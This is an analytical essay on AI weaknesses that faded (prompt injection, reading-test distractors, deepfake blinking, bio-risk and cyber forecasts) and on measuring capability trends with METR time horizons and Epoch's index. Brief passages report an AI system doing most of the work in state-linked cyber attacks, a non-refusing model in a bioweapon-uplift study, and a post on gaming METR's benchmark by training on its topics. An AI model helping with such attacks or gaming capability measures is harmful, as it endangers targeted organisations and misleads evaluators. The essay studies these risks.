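The most obvious explanation for why misleading inputs still work is that attackers adapt. Go provides good evidence. The program KataGo plays far better than any person, yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a much weaker program that beat it in more than 97% of games by exploiting a blind spot. Attempts to fix the blind spot then failed against new attackers. But spammers also adapt, and email providers have largely solved spam. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of it. A user can delete the occasional message that gets through, whereas one successful prompt injection could expose a company's files.

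This suggests that the required reliability matters more than the opponent. The need for high reliability delayed driverless cars for years, and it explains why an 82% average isn't enough at Epoch. Mathematical proof has an even stricter standard, but AI has met it because a model can fail any number of times in private and publish only the proofs that pass a software check, whereas a car can't retry a turn after a crash.

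Much of AI systems' trouble with research and design is probably due to the lack of a quick way to check the work. A program can't easily decide whether an experiment was worth running, and models that rate their own output above better work aren't reliable judges either. But image generators learned to put the right objects in the right places even though no simple program could grade their pictures. They had huge numbers of pictures to learn from, and developers improved the captions. There are far fewer records of how a good researcher chooses between two projects, and the rejected options usually aren't written down.

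A shortage of physical data has held back robot hands but not racing drones. In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues reported that Swift, a drone trained mostly in simulation, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. With some correction from real flights, a simulator can reproduce flight well enough for training. Cloth, food and the slip of an object between two fingers are much harder to simulate, so data from real robots matters more for robot hands.

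Developers also have less reason to fix some weaknesses than others. Local voting rules matter to most users for only a few weeks every two years, which may partly explain why chatbots differed so much in October. But in general, incentives are a poor explanation for which weaknesses last. Counting letters was worth very little, yet models got much better at it, largely as a side effect of learning to reason step by step. Companies spent tens of billions of dollars on automated driving and still missed their target dates by years.

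In each of these comparisons, the field where the weakness disappeared had a substitute for what was missing. Drones had simulators, mathematicians had proof checkers, and spam filters had users who could tolerate a few mistakes. Agents that read untrusted documents don't yet have any of these for the attacks that matter most. A simulator can provide practice against known attacks, but not against attacks that haven't been invented yet.

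## When did safety and policy work rely on weaknesses that went away?

People who protect the public from AI misuse have to decide which threats to prepare for, and they may dismiss a threat because current models are too weak to pose it. If no model can write a convincing email, for example, a bank has no reason to train its staff to deal with convincing AI-written emails. The bank should reconsider when models improve, but people often keep such conclusions long after the weakness is gone.

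### Old failures in new papers

Bowman found researchers relying on weaknesses that had gone away in their own publications. His main example starts with SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question about it. In 2017 Jia and Liang added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not affect the answer. They picked the sentence that confused the system most in one version of the test and picked one at random in the other. The table gives scores out of 100.

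| System | Year | Original test | Most confusing sentence | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Errors on both versions fell by about half in two years, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described then-current systems. An award-winning 2020 paper used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems", although Jia and Liang had tested systems that predated modern pre-training.

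The weakness had shrunk but not disappeared. XLNet still lost 20 points when it read the most confusing sentences, while the people in Jia and Liang's study lost about 13. In 2024, Apple's researchers could still distract some models with irrelevant remarks. A careful author in 2020 could have written that models were easier to distract than people, but much harder than in 2017.

Part of the problem is that careful research takes time. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen papers analysing pre-trained models from a 2021 conference. None of them covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, the median gap was two years.

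Ten papers is a small sample, but even a two-year gap matters a lot when models change quickly. A paper published at the end of 2026 with that gap would describe models from the end of 2024, when the best ones solved under 2% of FrontierMath problems. Anyone reviewing the published research will therefore compare new models' successes with old models' failures, and the failures may make the successes seem doubtful.

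Bowman also objects to how researchers cite test sets built from a model's own errors. Similar models will do badly on these sets too, however able they are. Even a careful person could score zero on a test built this way, because people often disagree about language questions that depend on judgement, and the test could include only questions on which that person disagreed with the majority. Researchers have still cited low scores on these sets as evidence that models ignore words like "not".

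Bowman thinks mistakes like these are especially harmful to work on AI safety. By 2021, people who studied catastrophic risks from AI were paying more and more attention to language models, but they had little contact with the researchers who knew those models best. Bowman argues that people need an accurate account of what the models can do, whether or not the risks are real. If they are, a lot of research needs to change direction, and if they aren't, someone should show this before money and regulation go to the wrong place.

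Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best one available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. He was just as critical of hype, such as a 2018 claim that machine translation had matched people. He also didn't assume that progress would remove every fault, and saw no reason to believe that larger models would satisfactorily resolve biases about race and gender.

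### The International AI Safety Reports

Official bodies sometimes report on the same subject every year or so, so readers can see how their views changed. One such series began in May 2024 with the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI interim report*, by 75 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It noted that language models could rarely produce a coherent paragraph five years earlier, but that some could now hold a conversation and write "short computer programs". It described AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as risks that "could emerge", though researchers disagreed about how likely they were.

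Eight months later, the first full *International AI Safety Report* dropped the word "short" and said AI could "write computer programs". It also had new evidence about hacking and biological attacks. By then, one major company had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium".

By October 2025, the International AI Safety Report team had decided that one report a year was too slow, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they were publishing an early update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Since January, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. In another test, models' success rate at writing a working attack on a known software flaw at the first attempt had risen from below 10% to almost 30% within the year. The following February, the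 *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that capabilities were improving "faster than many experts anticipated".

This is an admission that many experts had expected too little progress, but it doesn't show that the 2024 edition was wrong. That edition, which described itself as a snapshot, reported that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. This range was so wide that hardly any result could have contradicted it, and that it gave governments little help in deciding what to prepare for.

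Parts of the 2026 edition are out of date too. BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* picked out three weaknesses from it: counting objects in images, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors. The experts had also listed mathematics that needs novel insight, which AI managed before the end of the year. They had warned that the pace of progress was hard to predict, but a legislature that takes two years to pass a law will probably still base it on an edition that is out of date by the time the law takes effect.

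### Britain's assessments of cyber attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, makes firmer forecasts and uses probability terms with fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

The NCSC published its first assessment of AI, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. A third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028, as does the agency's annual review from November 2026. The table compares some of the agency's judgements over this period.

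| Date | Judgement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks are unlikely, and finding flaws and writing malicious software will continue to rely on human expertise | To 2025 |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely, and skilled people will have to stay involved | To 2027 |
| November 2026 | Attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malicious software to hold critical infrastructure to ransom | By 2028 |

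The first judgement seems to have held, since no publicly known attack from 2024 clearly contradicts it. Evidence against the second appeared within months, when Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few decision points for each target.

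Skilled people were therefore still involved, as the NCSC had forecast, but their involvement protected defenders much less than it appears to. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many attacks.

On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws with AI's help, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining free hacking software with cheap open models. The following month, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

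The May 2025 forecast may not have failed, because it was about "advanced" attacks. The NCSC found that the autumn attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. The agency had also predicted that AI would mostly improve existing attack methods rather than create new ones, and so far it has been right. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still used known flaws, stolen passwords and deception.

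The organisations that the agency advises had relied on a different weakness, attackers' lack of time. A company could run old software or leave a password key in a forgotten file, and often nothing happened because nobody had the patience to look. The NCSC now warns that AI can find in minutes a key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The agency had said its assessments could change. In the 2024 assessment, it assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI and told readers to keep that assumption under review. In the 2025 assessment, it warned that "technical surprise is likely". A reader who took "unlikely" to mean "won't happen" would have misread both, since about three in ten events that a good forecaster calls unlikely in the agency's sense will happen.

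### Help with biological weapons

In January 2024, two studies tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. Neither found a statistically significant effect.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, had 12 teams of about three people play attackers planning a biological attack. Four teams used only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts graded how workable the plans were, and those from teams with a model did not score significantly higher.

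With so few teams, the study could have missed a substantial effect. A standard test comparing eight teams with four has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is nearly two standard deviations. The average height difference between men and women is about that large, relative to the variation within each sex.

The RAND researchers concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan a biological attack. They noted that they had not measured how far short the models fell, and they recommended watching later models. Anyone who cited the study as proof that language models could not help with biological weapons was claiming more than the researchers had.

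OpenAI's larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 access used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, access to GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

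OpenAI reported that these gains were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons it had made. Such corrections reduce false alarms. If a study makes ten independent comparisons and the model has no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But the corrections also make real effects easier to miss. Gary Marcus, who usually criticises people for overrating language models, argued that OpenAI's correction was too strict and that the results were worrying. His objection is strong because the study was meant as an early warning, and a false alarm may be much less harmful than a missed real effect.

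OpenAI called the result inconclusive and a starting point for more research. It also noted that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. Neither study tested laboratory work.

Developers became more cautious in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues list three examples. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The companies could no longer rule out that these models would help someone make a weapon, though they had not proved it. In 2024 many people were reassured that studies had failed to show such help, but by 2025 the developers wanted evidence that there was none.

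Some of the 2025 evidence did show a benefit. In a small trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, people who used the model averaged 63% on a planning task, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. Results from a real laboratory were more reassuring. In a randomised trial of 153 novices, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), about 5% of those with language models completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet.

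The group with models did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though chance could explain this. So few people in either group finished that the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025. Still, it suggests that models became useful for planning before they could help beginners much with laboratory work. By 2025, policies that relied on models being bad at planning needed revision, but the difficulty of laboratory work still offered some protection.

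### Advice on spotting fakes

Advice to the public has relied on temporary weaknesses more openly than any official forecast has. In June 2018, Li, Chang and Lyu of the University at Albany described a way to use blinking to detect deepfakes, which are videos where AI has altered or replaced a person's face. A healthy adult blinks every few seconds, but people in the deepfakes of the time seldom did. This was because the software had learned from photographs, and few published photographs show someone with their eyes shut.

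Newspapers and websites turned this into a tip for viewers. But within weeks of putting their paper online, the researchers received links to fake videos in which people blinked more normally. Lyu had already identified a fix, training the software on pictures of closed eyes or on video. That August, he wrote that forgers would get better and researchers would have to keep finding new ways to detect fakes.

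After this weakness had gone away, the MIT Media Lab's *Detect Fakes* guide still suggested checking whether a person blinks too little or too much, though it listed this among several clues and warned that no single sign was conclusive.

Technical detectors can go out of date in the same way. Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and some detectors looked for this signal on the assumption that deepfakes lacked it. In *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), Seibold and colleagues found a realistic pulse in recent deepfakes, carried over from the real video used to drive the fake face.

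For years, banks and government agencies told people to look for bad spelling and grammar in fraudulent emails, and the NCSC's guide for small businesses said such mistakes were common. By January 2024, the NCSC was warning that AI could write to victims without the mistakes that often reveal fraud. It expected even people who knew a lot about security to have difficulty telling whether an email was genuine.

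An experiment later that year supported the warning. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent test emails to 101 volunteers. The volunteers clicked a link in 54% of the emails that AI had researched and written by itself, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% of ordinary mass-produced fraud emails.

Clues like these tend not to last, because forgers can read the advice too and learn what to fix. Once they have fixed it, the advice does harm, since a viewer who has learned that fakes don't blink is more likely to trust one that does. Advice that doesn't depend on the quality of the fake avoids this problem. If a caller who sounds like a relative asks for money, hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number works however good the imitation is.

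### Dangers that people overestimated

Safety work has also assumed that models had abilities they lacked, or that their abilities mattered more than they did. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

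Many researchers thought the fear was exaggerated, and for GPT-2 they were right. The model often became incoherent within a paragraph, as the 2024 interim report's description of models from that period suggests. But the uses that OpenAI feared became practical with later models, as the email experiment showed. OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The delay kept the full model from outside researchers for about nine months and gave people a reason to doubt later warnings.

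Fear about the 2024 elections was much more widespread. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information, including AI-generated content, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Some deepfakes did appear, including a phone call to thousands of voters just before the New Hampshire primary in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the false information its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections.

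In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan found that in half of the cases, nobody was trying to deceive voters. Some candidates, for example, used AI to translate their own speeches. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that a shortage of fakes had never held back political lies, because people who want to believe something will accept a crude fake or a real picture with a false caption.

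Here the forecasters were right that AI could make convincing fakes but wrong about what would follow. The evidence has limits, since Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure and nobody can count the fakes shared in private messages. Precautions may also have helped, though when a danger doesn't occur, it can be hard to tell whether a precaution worked or was unnecessary. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused over 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the election.

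Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many of the AI products that companies and governments buy don't do what the seller claims. Some attempt tasks that may be impossible, such as judging a person's character from their face. Others have design faults, fail when conditions change, or never had the advertised abilities. The paper argues that the usual debate overlooks this more basic harm because both promoters and critics of AI tend to assume that a product works, and then argue about whether its use is fair or wise.

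Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues checked the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Talk of very powerful AI can make this problem worse, because a buyer who has heard that AI will soon outperform doctors may not think to ask for evidence about the product on sale. Raji and colleagues want regulators to apply existing laws on defective goods and false advertising, and to make sellers show that a system works before anyone debates its ethics.

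This is compatible with Bowman's argument, because Bowman was writing about the best research models and what their successors might do, while Raji and colleagues were writing about products already in use, many of which did not use language models. The two positions seem to conflict only when people talk about "AI" without naming the system they mean. A health ministry can reasonably prepare for much better medical AI and also refuse to buy the sepsis alarms sold today.

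### Anchoring or reasonable caution?

People anchor when they move too little from a starting point despite having reason to move further, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Someone who tests the available systems for a weakness, dates the result and explains what could change it hasn't anchored, even if the result later goes out of date.

Judged this way, the original researchers mostly did well. RAND's researchers limited their conclusion to existing models, Lyu predicted that the blinking clue would fail, and the NCSC stated its assumptions and the period it was forecasting. The mistakes came mainly from people who repeated such findings without the date. They shortened "deepfakes of early 2018 seldom blink" to "deepfakes don't blink", and presented a result about reading systems from 2017 as a fact about neural networks.

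Another check is to compare successive statements by the same body. A forecaster who already expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now, so good forecasters revise upwards about as often as downwards. The international reports described AI as more capable in each of three successive revisions. This is at most weak evidence of anchoring, because three upward revisions in a row would happen one time in eight even if upward and downward revisions were equally likely. The later editions may also simply record real progress. A fair test would need successive forecasts for the same date, and neither the international reports nor the NCSC's assessments contain many.

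Putting a date on a claim helps only if someone can still change the decision based on it. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open models, whose weights anyone can download, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. This was reasonably cautious, and officials can apply stricter rules to later models if the evidence changes. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and those people can keep improving it with better prompts, tools and further training. A developer who publishes a model's weights because it failed a test of dangerous abilities is therefore also betting that nobody will later find a way to make it pass.

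## How is a trend in AI capability measured and extended?

To measure how fast models are improving, researchers need a scale that keeps working as the models get better. Most benchmarks don't provide one, because the best models soon score close to 100%. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how many hours they take a human.

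The time horizon measures AI capability by the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software.

### From stopwatch to curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then gives a model the tools it needs and runs it on the same task six times. A program marks the results, and staff check suspicious passes for cheating.

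For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The left side, called the log-odds, falls by *b* each time the task length doubles, and a more able model has a higher *a*. The log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the 50% horizon is the task length at which the right side is zero.

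Suppose that *a* is 4.2 and *b* is 0.6. The right side is zero when log₂ *t* is 7, which gives a 50% horizon of 128 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39, so log₂ *t* is 4.69 and the 80% horizon is 26 minutes. On an eight-hour task, the same model would succeed about 24% of the time.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't give a model an even chance at every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

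### Seven months, or four?

METR first estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised its figures using 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% ranges where METR published them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
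| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The long-run figure barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

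Estimates for individual models are much less certain. The revised time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR released an updated plot with longer tasks in November. The previous plot had a doubling time of four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

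If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) in two years. The table starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and uses a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | New horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 129 hours (3 weeks) |
| 131 days | 48-fold | 575 hours (14 weeks) |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 768 hours (19 weeks) |
| 89 days | 300-fold | 3,600 hours (90 weeks) |

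Over two years, the starting point affects the forecast more than the doubling time does, though people usually argue about the doubling time. The top of Opus 4.6's range is 12 times the bottom, whereas using a doubling time of four months instead of seven changes the forecast by a factor of 6. The doubling time becomes the larger source of uncertainty only after nearly three years.

### Why 2% to 4% is a large step

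Many people extend benchmark scores with a straight line through the percentages, which goes wrong near 0% and 100% because scores there move slowly even if ability is rising steadily. The log-odds scale corrects for this. A rise from 2% to 4% takes the odds of success from 1:49 to 1:24 and adds 0.71 to the log-odds. A rise from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08, about a ninth as much.

For the model in the earlier example, with *b* at 0.6, a rise from 2% to 4% on tasks of a given length means that its horizon has more than doubled. If horizons double every four months, that rise takes nearly five months, while a rise from 50% to 52% takes about two weeks. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, extending the trend in a straight line gives 14% after another five years. Repeating the same yearly step in log-odds gives about 60%.

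Three successive OpenAI models scored 0.43%, 7.8% and 62.7% on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. The first gain looks much smaller than the second in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds, at 2.98 and 2.99. The match is partly luck, because ARC Prize's score also depends on how few actions a model uses, and two gains are weak evidence of a trend. Even so, the rise from 0.43% to 7.8% was a much stronger warning of further gains than it looked.

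A small rise in score is also less reliable on a short test. Going from 2% to 4% on a 100-question test means two more correct answers, which could easily be chance. On a 1,000-question test, it means 20 more, which is unlikely to be chance. At the top of the scale, errors in the answer key limit the score. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, a perfect model will seem stuck at 97%.

### One scale for many benchmarks

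Epoch AI uses log-odds to combine dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, chosen so that the following formula fits all the known scores as closely as possible:

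log-odds of the score = *s* × (*C* − *D*)

Benchmarks can be placed on the same difficulty scale when they share a model. Suppose that every slope is 1 and model X scores 73% on test A and 50% on test B. These scores are log-odds of about 1 and 0, so B is one unit harder than A. Model Y never took A, but it scores 73% on B and 27%, a log-odds of about -1, on a new test, C. Y is therefore one unit more able than X, and C is two units harder than B. The formula predicts that X, which never took C, would score about 12% on it.

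The index lets Epoch follow progress after individual benchmarks saturate. Progress on it became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, about when METR's trend steepened. But its units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and nobody can say what job a model with 160 points could do. METR's hours are easier to understand, but they depend on measuring how long people take to do the tasks.

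### How fast does forecast error grow?

Any extrapolation needs an error range, and Farmer and Lafond derived a simple one in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with a permanent effect. A forecaster estimates the drift from past changes and projects it forward.

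This forecast goes wrong for two reasons. Over *τ* years, the shocks add up to a variance of *τσ*², where *σ* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only *m* past changes, so it has a variance of *σ*²/*m*, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by *τ*. Together they give

variance of the forecast error = *σ*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Shocks matter more than error in the estimated trend when the forecast is short, but the trend error matters more once the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

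Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They repeatedly picked a past year, made a forecast from the previous few years of data, and compared it with what happened. Errors grew with time much as the theory predicted, but were larger than the simple formula gives because good years tended to follow good years.

The arithmetic used for costs also applies to the logarithms of METR's horizons. If the yearly shock is typically one doubling and the forecaster has three years of data, the forecast would typically be too high or too low by the factor shown in the table. About a third of outcomes would differ from the forecast by more than that.

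| Years ahead | From shocks alone | With the error in the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 13 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 96 |

A two-year forecast of 64-fold growth would then have a typical range from about 18-fold to 230-fold. That range is wide, but even 18-fold growth is a large change. A ten-year forecast would be nearly useless. Farmer and Lafond also began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no clear improvement, so their forecast errors describe technologies that kept improving. The formula would fail for a trend on an S-curve that is about to flatten.

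### Do METR's tasks produce the trend?

*How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the trend follows almost automatically from rising accuracy on one set of tasks and the assumption of a logistic curve. A developer could therefore lengthen a model's horizon by training it on the topics METR tests.

Training on the test is a real danger. But METR's method estimates horizons without using release dates (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), so it doesn't force the points onto a straight line over time. METR also found exponential growth in several other fields, though at very different levels.

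Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped the assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time a person needs for it doubles. They found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

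They also estimated each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's plot therefore seems to track something real about software ability, and the doubtful part is the conversion into hours.

That conversion is least reliable for long tasks. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Across the whole set, 29% of tasks had no usable timing. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the timings could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

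The doubling time stays the same if METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are all wrong by the same factor. For example, if every task really took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would not change. It would be wrong only if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but could not test this without more data from METR.

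Time horizons are harder to measure for the newest models, because when a model passes nearly every task, its horizon depends on a few long ones. Correcting a mistake in METR's curve-fitting in March 2026 cut recent horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less (METR, 2026). Adding longer tasks helps, but they may not extend the same scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with human completion time at the same rate once tasks take longer than about a day.

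### Passing tests and doing the work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, but real work is messier. Models scored substantially lower when METR had people judge their code as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In another METR study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest version of this argument, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. For the same models, the 80% horizon that Naam derived from benchmarks was 33 times the one measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. In September, the benchmark estimate for the best model was 26.7 hours, and OpenAI's own figure was about 12 minutes.

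Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of real requests are impossible or too vague, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. In the earlier example, that would cut the 80% horizon from 26 minutes to about 5. Naam's benchmark figures are also uncertain, because they come from converting scores on Epoch's index into METR's hours at lengths where METR has few tasks. But a fivefold correction still leaves a large gap, and the figures from real projects are a better guide for a company planning to hand over such work.

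Horizons at work can be shorter than benchmark horizons and still grow at the same rate. If they also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. Naam argues that the delay is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If this continues, it would be serious evidence against extending METR's trend line to ordinary work, though four months is a short record.

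### Computing power, data and harder problems

A trend can also end because developers run out of the resources that drive it. If the largest training run cost $1 billion and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $729 billion after six years, close to the total of about $760 billion that Alphabet and other large technology companies are now investing. Growth in spending will eventually have to slow, and part of the AI trend will probably slow with it.

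Training text is also limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that developers would use up the public supply of human writing between 2026 and 2032. This limit matters less now that developers can train models by rewarding correct answers, at least on tasks where a program can check them.

Mukunda (2026) argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that progress will also slow because each gain is harder than the last. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. AI has advanced fastest where feedback is quick and clear, as in coding, so the remaining problems are ones where extra intelligence helps less. For example, a cancer trial takes years however clever its designers are.

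Mukunda also cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI makes 80% of a research project ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the project goes only 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, the project would go only five times faster.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years without a clear matching rise in new ideas, because researchers concentrate on the same popular methods. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, since organisations have to learn by using it and can't rush its adoption where mistakes are dangerous.

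The chip example also shows that a trend can continue as the problems get harder. Chip makers kept doubling density for decades, though each doubling was harder than the last, because they kept hiring more researchers. An 18-fold rise in researchers over about 40 years is only about 7% a year. Harder problems slow a trend only if effort grows too slowly to make up for them, and AI may now be supplying some of that effort itself.

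According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and it saw no strong diminishing returns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

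Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI from speeding up research at all. Davidson adds that such a shortage could still take effect later. The trend hasn't slowed on current evidence, and these arguments are better reasons to widen a forecast for 2030 than to expect a halt in 2027.

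### What an average leaves out

A skill can go a year without improving and have no visible effect on the trend in a benchmark's overall score. Suppose a benchmark has ten kinds of task and a model scores 50% on each. Over the next year, its log-odds of success rise by 1 on nine of them, which brings its score on each to 73.1%, and stay the same on the tenth. Its overall score is then 70.8%, compared with 73.1% if it had improved equally on all ten. On a test with 300 tasks, chance alone could produce that difference.

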